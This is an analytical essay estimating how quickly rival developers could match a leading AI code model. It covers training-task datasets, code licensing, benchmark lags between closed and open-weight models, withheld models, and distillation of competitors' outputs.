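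Kaplan had a second worry, which more code wouldn't fix. If a model makes mistakes at a constant rate, its chance of writing a correct program falls exponentially with the program's length. A model that gets 99.9% of tokens right would finish a 1,000-token program without a mistake 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token program less than 1% of the time. Kaplan thought the solution was probably for models to work as people do, writing bad code and changing it until it works. A file on GitHub usually shows only the finished program. To practise revising code, a model needs somewhere to run it and a way to tell whether it works.

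### How a repository becomes a training task

OpenAI was already building such tasks in 2021. Chen and colleagues ran the tests of open-source projects, recorded each function's inputs and outputs, and turned the records into about 40,000 small problems. They took another 10,000 from programming contests and interview practice sites. They had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and discarded any it never solved, because those were either ambiguous or too hard. Training on correct solutions to the rest raised Codex's score on a set of short Python problems from 28.8% to 37.7%.

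Each of those problems required a single function. Later tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, require a model to repair a whole project. SWE-Gym was the first public collection of real tasks like this that was ready for training. Pan, Wang and colleagues built it in four steps, which they describe in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024).

1. They chose 358 active Python projects, each with more than 500 stars and more than 500 pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code.
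2. They looked for pull requests that had fixed a reported problem. For each one, a script saved the report, the code as it stood before the fix, and the project's tests. This produced 64,689 candidates.
3. They recreated the setting in which the old code had run, with the right version of every library it depended on. This took so much manual work that they did it for only 11 of the projects.
4. They ran the tests on the old code and again with the human fix. They kept a task only if the fix made more tests pass, which left 2,438 tasks.

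The whole job took about 200 hours of human work, or five minutes per finished task, and 10,000 hours of processor time. That is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that can afford a frontier training run.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, made tasks more cheaply by setting up each project first and then creating bugs in it. An AI agent installs the project and gets its tests running, and a person spends about seven minutes checking the result. The software can then create bugs by having a language model rewrite a function, making small automatic edits such as deleting a condition, undoing an old pull request, or combining several bugs. A change becomes a task if it makes a previously passing test fail, and a language model can write a bug report to go with it. Yang and colleagues made 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of work. That cost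 included bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks, but writing the rest would have added only about $1,000.

| Collection | Tasks | Projects | Where the tasks come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (2024) | 2,438 | 11 | real fixes, set up largely by hand |
| SWE-smith (2025) | 50,137 | 128 | bugs added to working code |
| SWE-rebench (2025) | 21,336 | 3,468 | real fixes, set up automatically |
| SWE-rebench V2 (2026) | 32,079 | 3,617 | real fixes in 20 languages, set up automatically |

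Both versions of SWE-rebench draw on far more projects because software installs them. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes the original process, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends it beyond Python. V2 also includes more than 120,000 tasks made from pull requests that weren't linked to a reported problem.

Training on tasks like these can greatly improve a model. Using only 491 examples of successful work, Pan and colleagues raised an open-weight model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked problems, from 7.0% to 20.6%. Yang and colleagues used 5,016 examples to raise a similar model's score to 40.2%. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) used a larger collection of real tasks to raise a newer model's score from 22.0% to 64.0%.

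These results overstate what the public tasks can do on their own, because the training examples in SWE-Gym and SWE-smith came from closed models, mainly Anthropic's Claude. When Pan and colleagues had their model learn from its own successes instead, it didn't improve in their main set-up, though it did in a second one that guided it through fixed stages.

It's also unclear how far artificial bugs can replace real ones. Yang and colleagues trained small models on equal numbers of examples of each kind. The models trained on undone pull requests solved 9.2% of problems, compared with 8.6% for those trained on small automatic edits, a difference well within the margin of error. But *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* compared whole collections of tasks and found that SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than SWE-Gym, despite being about 20 times as large. Making more artificial bugs in the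 same few projects may not add much.

Automatic tests also have problems. *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that most training tasks come from automated processes whose tests nobody has checked, so a model can miss a reward for a correct fix or get one for a bad one. Running every long attempt in its own sealed-off copy of the project is also slow, which limits how much training a developer can do.

In judging whether others could replace a leading developer, I'd put more weight on task size. The typical SWE-smith bug changes five lines, and the average SWE-Gym fix changes about 70 lines in two or three files.

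Such fixes are small tasks for the best models of 2026, and *SWE-rebench V2* leaves long tasks that span several connected services for future work. Public tasks could therefore help a rival reach levels the leaders passed some time ago, but they are probably too easy to teach a frontier model much.

### What stays private

A company that runs a popular code model can see which suggestions its users accept, what they correct and where they give up. It can train on these sessions if its terms allow. There is little measured evidence that this helps, and what exists is old. Chen and colleagues mention an autocomplete tool that Facebook built for its own programmers, which improved when trained on suggestions that users had accepted. A commenter on Trazzi's article expected a feedback loop in which a more useful model attracts more users, who then supply more data. That is plausible, but the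 Facebook result concerns short completions and is weak evidence about sessions in which an agent works for hours.

Companies also keep most of their code private. *CIDR* (2026), which presents a collection of industrial code, reviews the well-known open datasets and finds that they all draw only on public repositories. An AI company's internal code may be especially useful for training a model to do AI research, because it includes experiments and fixes that outsiders never see.

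Developers can also buy training tasks from specialist suppliers. Buyers and sellers have little reason to publish what these tasks contain or how much they help, so outsiders can't easily judge their value. The low cost of SWE-smith suggests that simple tasks aren't worth much. Suppliers can charge more for long tasks that need an expert to design them and check the answers.

A cut-off would affect these kinds of data differently. A supplier could sell similar tasks to the stopped developer's rivals, unless it had promised not to. If customers switched to a rival, the rival would get their future sessions, but their past sessions would stay with the stopped developer, as would its internal code. Rivals never had that material, so they wouldn't be slowed by its loss. But it may be part of why the developer was ahead, and rivals would need a substitute to reach the developer's next level.

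### Laws and access rules

Programmers can ask BigCode to remove their code from The Stack, but only 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared the data for its first StarCoder model, according to The Turing Way, an open handbook on data science. BigCode still acts on these requests, and *The Stack* now has a version that excludes repositories whose owners opted out before 29 July 2026. An opt-out from The Stack doesn't bind a company that copies code from GitHub for itself.

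Licences could matter much more. Kocetkov and colleagues describe both sides of the dispute as of 2022. Some programmers argue that a model is a derivative work of its training code, so the model and its output must comply with that code's licences. Advocates of copyleft have made this argument most forcefully, but Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, has made it for permissive licences too. He helped bring a lawsuit over Copilot against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others think training is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. Chen and colleagues took that view in their paper on Codex.

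If courts limited training to permissively licensed code, developers would lose most of the public supply. Kocetkov and colleagues studied code in 30 languages and found that only 11% of it by volume was permissively licensed. For Python, the share was 26%. They found no licence in more than 80% of repositories. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* warns that the public has no right to reuse unlicensed code, yet the second and third versions of The Stack include it.

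Stricter collections give some idea of how much code would remain after a strict ruling. *Common Corpus* (2025) has 283 billion tokens of permissively licensed code, nearly six times as much as Codex was trained on. That is about a seventeenth of the training set of The Stack v3, though its filters differ and its code is older. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) is stricter about repositories with several licences, and accepts them only if all the licences are open. A strict ruling would probably make code models worse without preventing anyone from training them.

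Even permissive licences usually require credit. In *Legal issue(s)*, Cirr complained on Hugging Face that The Stack contained his code without the licence texts that should accompany it. There is no simple way to credit everyone whose code is among the millions of files used to train a model, so a court that strictly enforced this requirement could prevent developers from training on permissively licensed code as well. If the ruling applied to every developer, rivals couldn't simply keep using the same data.

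A developer needs both the right to use public code and access to the files. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), users of The Stack v2 must accept the original licences, the dataset's own terms, Software Heritage's principles for training language models, and updates that remove code on request. They also have to fetch the files themselves from Software Heritage, because the dataset contains only identifiers. The third version includes the files, so a developer that has downloaded it can start training without anyone's help.

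GitHub, which Microsoft owns, could still make future copying harder. Gao and colleagues had to split their search into many small queries because GitHub returned at most 1,000 results for each. Tighter limits wouldn't affect copies people already have, but those copies would go out of date. A model trained only on The Stack v3 would have no training data on programming tools released after August 2025. If a company had permission to keep collecting code, its advantage would grow each year.

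## How long do rivals take to match a leading code model?

If one developer's training is stopped for a long time, the delay to progress depends mainly on how far ahead that developer was. Since 2021, large American companies have usually matched each other's best code models within weeks or a few months. Open-weight models have taken longer, from about three months to a year. Much of that range comes from the choice of test, because rivals that are behind tend to do better on public tests than on private ones or on real work.

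### From Codex to Code Llama

OpenAI measured Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that its researchers wrote by hand so that the model wouldn't have seen the answers on GitHub. Each problem gives the name of a function and a short description of what it should do. The model writes the function, and the answer counts only if it passes all of the problem's tests, about eight on average. The usual score is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt.

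The table lists Codex and some of the models that followed it, with the scores their developers reported.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Open-weight | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Codex | OpenAI | 12 billion | no | 28.8% |
| February 2022 | PolyCoder | Carnegie Mellon University | 2.7 billion | yes | 5.6% |
| March 2022 | CodeGen | Salesforce | 16 billion | yes | 29.3% |
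| April 2022 | PaLM-Coder | Google | 540 billion | no | 36.0% |
| May 2023 | StarCoder | BigCode | 15.5 billion | yes | 33.6% |
| August 2023 | Code Llama – Python | Meta | 34 billion | yes | 53.7% |

CodeGen matched Codex after eight and a half months, scoring half a percentage point higher, a difference of less than one problem out of 164. PolyCoder had come out a month earlier. It was much smaller and solved few of the problems, although its developers found that it predicted C code better than Codex did. Google passed Codex by a clear margin after nine months, with a model 45 times as large.

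By then OpenAI had improved on the original Codex. When Microsoft researchers tested a newer version in mid-2022, it solved 47% of the problems. Open-weight models first passed that score about a year later, in mid-2023, after OpenAI had reported 67% for GPT-4. On this test, open-weight developers took longer to match the newer Codex than the original.

HumanEval became less useful soon afterwards. By mid-2024 the best models solved about 90% of the problems, so their scores barely distinguished them. The tests also accepted some wrong solutions. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) expanded the tests for the same problems about 80-fold, and some models' scores fell by more than a quarter.

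Yang, Chiang and colleagues' *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found that 8% to 18% of HumanEval overlapped with public training collections, including the one behind StarCoder. They also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded versions of the test problems, and it scored about as well as GPT-4. A rival whose training data contained the test could therefore seem to have caught up when it hadn't.

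### How GPT-3 spread

The most careful study of how rivals catch up concerns GPT-3, the language model from which OpenAI made Codex. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, a series for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier (2022) examined nine models, including GPT-3. He gathered evidence on when each developer trained and announced its model, what resources the work required, and whether outsiders could get access to the model. He classed seven of the nine as similar to GPT-3 in design and at least comparable in ability.

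OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind finished training a stronger model, Gopher, about seven months later, but didn't announce it until December 2021. Anyone relying on announcements would have thought DeepMind was a year and a half behind. Outside researchers waited nearly two years after GPT-3 for a similar model they could run themselves. Meta released OPT-175B, which was the same size as GPT-3 and somewhat weaker, in May 2022, and researchers had to apply for the parameters.

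Cottier concluded that the biggest obstacle for followers was the cost of computing, and the next biggest was a shortage of people who knew how to run such large training jobs. OpenAI's paper sped followers up by showing that a model of this size was worth building. Open-source tools and donated computing helped groups that couldn't have paid for everything themselves.

Codex had about a fifteenth as many parameters as GPT-3, which probably explains much of why an open-weight developer matched Codex in less than half the time it took to match GPT-3. If so, the lags for early code models are a poor guide to today's, because the leading code models are now among the largest and most expensive models of any kind.

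### Coding agents since late 2025

Developers turned from HumanEval to SWE-bench, in which a model has to repair a whole project. When researchers introduced it in October 2023, the best model they tried, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the problems. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent that solved 13.9% of a sample. About three weeks later, researchers at Princeton published SWE-agent, which solved about 12% of the full set using GPT-4. They had written software that let an existing model search through files, edit them and run tests, and had not trained a new one. Anyone who paid for GPT-4 could use the software.

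A rival took months to match the underlying model. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62.3% of SWE-bench Verified. Four and a half months later, in July, the Chinese company Moonshot reported 65.8% for its open-weight Kimi K2. Both scores are the developers' own figures.

Many programmers noticed a larger jump at the end of that year. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's software development website, describes Claude Opus 4.5, used with Anthropic's Claude Code, as a key moment. It quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought a modest improvement had crossed "an invisible capability line" and opened up much harder problems. Another programmer, Adam Tornhill, stopped writing code by hand around then, after almost four decades.

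The article mentions OpenAI's GPT-5.2 alongside Opus 4.5. Epoch AI dates Opus 4.5 to 24 November and GPT-5.2 to 11 December, 17 days later. OpenAI can't have trained a large model from scratch in that time, so it must have been working on GPT-5.2 well before it could study Opus 4.5. Anthropic and OpenAI both released successors, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, on 5 February 2026.

It's harder to say when open-weight models reached the same level, because the jump barely showed up in general tests. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Opus 4.5 scores almost exactly the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed both in April 2026, five months after Opus 4.5. But because the index doesn't distinguish Opus 4.5 from GPT-5, Kimi K2.6's higher score doesn't show that it wrote software as well as Opus 4.5 did.

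PortBench is a better test for this purpose. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) created it and keeps the tasks private. A model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check the result. The scores below come from CAISI (2026) and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Model | Released | Open-weight | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
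|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | no | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, restricted | no | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | no | 81% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | yes | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | yes | 75% | 42% |

The two open-weight models came within four or five points of Opus 4.6 on the public test but trailed it by 16 and 18 points on the private one. CAISI thought GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model for coding when it came out. Yet it was well short of a model Anthropic had released four months earlier.

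Open-weight models may have become good enough for much of this work during the summer. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. By that standard, they lagged Opus 4.5 by eight or nine months. The standard is looser than equal ability, since a model can do many of the same tasks and still fail at the hardest ones.

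### Estimates of the gap in 2026

Epoch AI and CAISI publish estimates of how far followers are behind, and others have made estimates from data collected by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. All of them put many tests on a single scale and find the date when a leading model first reached the follower's score. They differ mainly in which tests they include.

CAISI borrows its method from the statistics of school examinations, treating models as students and test tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

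p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results, with each subject weighted equally. It reports ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solved a task nine times in ten, DeepSeek V4 Pro should have solved it about four times in ten. DeepSeek's model was roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

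Epoch AI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Its estimate of the average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*). Using Artificial Analysis data, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched each open-weight model with the earliest closed model that had scored at least as high.

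Several estimates concern hacking, which depends heavily on reading and writing code. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier on such tasks, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

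| Estimate | Follower | Compared with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | best open-weight models | closed models, all subjects | about 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5, all subjects | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open-weight models | closed models, all subjects | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4, all subjects | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
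| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | best open-weight models | closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.2 appears twice, with lags of 3.4 and 6 months. Z.ai, the model's developer, placed its coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind. The longest estimate, 6 months, comes from the evaluator that used private tests.

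The October estimate for hacking measures the lag back from that month, but GLM-5.3 was already available in August. Measuring from the model's release would shorten the lag by about two months.

Measuring the lag in months can also understate how far rivals still have to go. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI eight and a half months. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with GPT-5.4, while the top closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If every leading company had stopped that month, open-weight developers might have needed much longer than 3.4 months to reach 60.

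Amodei's statement that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart fits the public record well. In the nine weeks between 5 February and 8 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models that scored at least 155 on Epoch AI's index, although the uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between the scores.

The ranking of developers and the gaps between them keep changing. Google fell back for most of the year. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's new Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, three points behind the leaders, and that Google hadn't been so close since February. If the leader had stopped training in the summer, Google would have taken longer to replace it than the October figures suggest.

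CAISI's estimates of 6 and 8 months fall within the 6 to 12 months that Amodei gave for the lead over Chinese models. The estimates from Epoch AI and the Artificial Analysis data are shorter, which is consistent with his figure because he gave it as an upper limit.

The developer at the top of a general index doesn't always have the best code model. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch AI's index, it scored 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering alone, 167 to 164. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their test of professional work across 11 fields, but thought it was bad at software engineering. Stopping OpenAI's training in the autumn of 2026 would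 have halted the overall leader, but stopping Anthropic's would have affected the best available code model more directly.

### Why public tests make followers look closer

Developers choose which results to publish with a new model, and they prefer favorable ones. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro looked about as good as models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had chosen its tests in advance, put it eight months behind. The widest differences were on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including PortBench.

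The same thing happened with Kimi K3 in July. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asked them to build working attacks. The most capable models were able to run any code on the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 was unable to do so in any.

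Another test in the same study was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether one successful attempt counts as matching the leader.

The LessWrong article *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests more systematically. Both showed much the same trend over time, but the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the true lag would be close to the eight months that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agreement may be a coincidence, since Epoch AI and CAISI use different tests and compare slightly different models.

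Private tests can err in the other direction. People who want to keep their questions secret may run an open-weight model through an outside hosting company, which may run it badly and lower its scores. CAISI avoids this by running the models on its own servers and checking that it can reproduce some of the developer's results.

Even a private test usually consists of tasks that a computer can grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, instead gave models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design, data tools, short research reports and research planning. Each model had about as much background as a new employee and one attempt at each task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, which is worse than one would expect from a four-month lag.

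In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two companies' newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and four others on real tasks. Fable and Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index, but on the real tasks Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

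This is a small test of one organisation's work, and only part of that work is programming. With 11 tasks, as in October, failing one task completely would lower a model's score by 9 points. Still, a 17-point difference is hard to dismiss, and the index did not show it. It's unclear how many months the difference represents, because the test is too new to show how quickly models improve on it.

Unreleased models are another source of error, and can make a lead look smaller or larger than it is. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023, so anyone who judged OpenAI by its products that winter would have underestimated its lead by months. But followers also hold models back, as DeepMind did with Gopher, so release dates understate a lead only when the leader waits longer than its rivals.

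### Models that developers held back

Withheld models offer the closest test of how quickly rivals catch up when they can't use or copy the leader's newest work. The test is imperfect because a developer that withholds a model can keep training others.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper describing the design but released only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November.

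Students copied GPT-2 before then. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had trained a model of the same size, though it turned out to be weaker than OpenAI's. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released one that performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard tests they tried. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI hadn't released its training text, so they built a similar collection by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had.

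Withholding GPT-2 therefore kept the public from getting a model of that quality for about six months. But the students had the paper to work from, and many people could afford a $50,000 training run. A frontier code model in 2026 costs thousands of times as much to train, and its developer usually publishes far less about the training.

The first Claude was different because outsiders had neither the model nor a full description of it. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations interview, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the release by about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that delay, in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

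If Anthropic would otherwise have released Claude in about September 2022, the public got its first chatbot of this kind, ChatGPT, about two and a half months late. In the earlier formula, P was six months and L was about two and a half, so the delay was L, the smaller of the two. This estimate assumes ChatGPT was about as good as the withheld Claude, which isn't clear. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4 by that September, so Anthropic probably wasn't holding back the most capable model.

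Claude Mythos Preview is the most relevant case, since its main strengths were writing and attacking software. In April 2026, Anthropic limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and how closely it matched Mythos Preview varied by task. On PortBench, CAISI found that the two models' scores, 78% and 80%, were within the margin of error. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 was almost nine points behind. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in V8, it scored 41% to Mythos Preview's 57%.

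OpenAI had matched Mythos Preview at hacking by October. Mantell and Stewart gave GPT-6 Astra 171 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. OpenAI also reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench in *GPT-6 Astra*, though it may have run the test differently from CAISI. So for a rival American company, the lag was a few weeks on one programming test and at most about six months on hacking. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, so open-weight developers still hadn't matched Mythos Preview at hacking after six months.

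## Would rivals speed up or slow down without the leader?

Rivals would lose some of the leader's ideas but gain some of its chips, engineers and customers. For another large American company, both effects are probably small and might cancel out if only one competitor stopped. Companies that train on the outputs of American models would lose more, though mainly if several American developers stopped together. Stopping a developer would slow rivals most if it happened just before the developer showed that a new method worked.

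The gaps of weeks or months between developers don't show whether rivals would slow down without the leader, because they come from a period when the leader was selling models, publishing some of its research and losing staff to competitors. A company that is three months behind might need a year to reach the next level if it had nobody to copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this point about China in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They think the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese companies have their own chips, researchers and data, but also benefit from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage and the help of American models. The gap in months doesn't show how much each of these contributes.

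### Papers, and proof that a method works

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 helped the developers that followed it, as Google's paper on the transformer had helped OpenAI. The leading American companies now publish much less about training. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, didn't give the model's size.

Some of the most useful publications now come from companies that are behind. According to *America First*, several techniques that Chinese developers pioneered have become central to American models. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports one explanation of how Chinese companies keep up: DeepSeek openly releases a strong pretrained model, and the others do the later training themselves. If that is right, losing DeepSeek might slow Chinese open-weight developers more than losing a secretive American leader would.

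A product can help rivals even when its developer publishes little, because they learn from it that a method works. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem at length before answering, and developers now train coding agents in much the same way. OpenAI described the method only in outline, but DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek then released the open-weight R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares these quick followers to the runners who broke the four-minute mile soon after the first one did. It estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

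OpenAI had been working on the idea for much longer. Reuters reported on an early version of the project, then called Q*, in November 2023, ten months before o1 came out. Rivals may have saved most of a year by seeing the result, or they may have been close already. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, in February 2024. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement, which would hardly have been possible without earlier work. But a commenter in one online debate thought that many researchers had tinkered with the idea and that nobody else would have spent heavily on it until OpenAI showed that it worked. These views are compatible, because DeepSeek had the skill to build a reasoning model, as R1 shows, but might not have invested in one without OpenAI's example.

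Something similar happened in biology. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than its competitors. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built its own version, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half as much computing.

These cases show how quickly others can follow a demonstration, but not how long they would have waited without one. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method immediately would need months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need from others.

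Economists have estimated such spillovers in other industries. Epoch AI cites one estimate that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. By that estimate, if a developer doing a fifth of the research stopped, each remaining company's market value would fall by 4% to 6%. Market value is a poor measure of how fast a company improves its models, but the estimate gives no reason to expect rivals to stall.

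### What companies disclosed about distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is the most direct way to copy a model without having its parameters. Companies routinely distill their own models. The 2026 dispute was about companies that distilled a competitor's model without permission.

In February, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that Chinese companies were running coordinated distillation campaigns, Lawfare reported. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had made nearly 29 million more (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*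 (2026), named seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | disclosed in February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | disclosed in February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | disclosed in February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
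| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

Many of the exchanges concerned programming, the use of software tools and long tasks, so code models were among the main targets. The copying could also be quick. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

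None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba hadn't answered a Chinese newspaper's request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Three months later, Anthropic named seven companies, including SenseTime.

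The counts come from Anthropic, which campaigns for stricter controls on chip exports to China and argues that distillation undermines them. But US agencies have made similar accusations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes a September advisory in which they named six Chinese companies. The article adds that the published figures don't show how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

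### How much distillation helps

The number of exchanges shows how much the companies wanted Claude's outputs, but not how much their models improved. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't give a figure.

In published experiments, training on another model's output has produced large gains on narrow tasks. *PassNet* (2026) tested models on writing code that makes neural networks run faster. Training an open-weight model on 3,899 examples of Claude's work raised its score from 0.139 to 0.371, closing 86% of the gap to frontier models, which scored 0.410.

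However, the benefit depends heavily on the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small model on worked solutions from three commercial models. On school-level maths problems, its accuracy reached 52–55%, compared with 3% after training on questions and final answers alone. On a harder maths test, it reached only 12–16%, compared with 11%.

Long programming tasks may be especially hard to learn by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate another model, its teacher. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that the student learns from situations the teacher reached, but when it works alone, its own mistakes lead it into situations the teacher never faced. More of these mistakes accumulate in longer tasks. A developer can reduce the problem with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises recovering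 from its own errors, but that requires computing power and a supply of tasks. The paper concludes that it is too early to say how far distillation can erode a leader's advantage.

Epoch AI has published the closest thing to an independent estimate for whole models, a weak guess that distillation can reduce the computing a follower needs several-fold. That would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing but not remove it. The possibility is worth taking seriously partly because MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas DeepSeek used about 4 billion to distill R1 into smaller models.

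We can convert this guess into months with the growth rates used earlier. A developer whose chips, methods and budget all improve at those rates would need about five and a half months to make up for a threefold loss of efficiency, three and a half months for a twofold loss, and about eight months for a fivefold loss. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so losing distillation completely could nearly double the gap.

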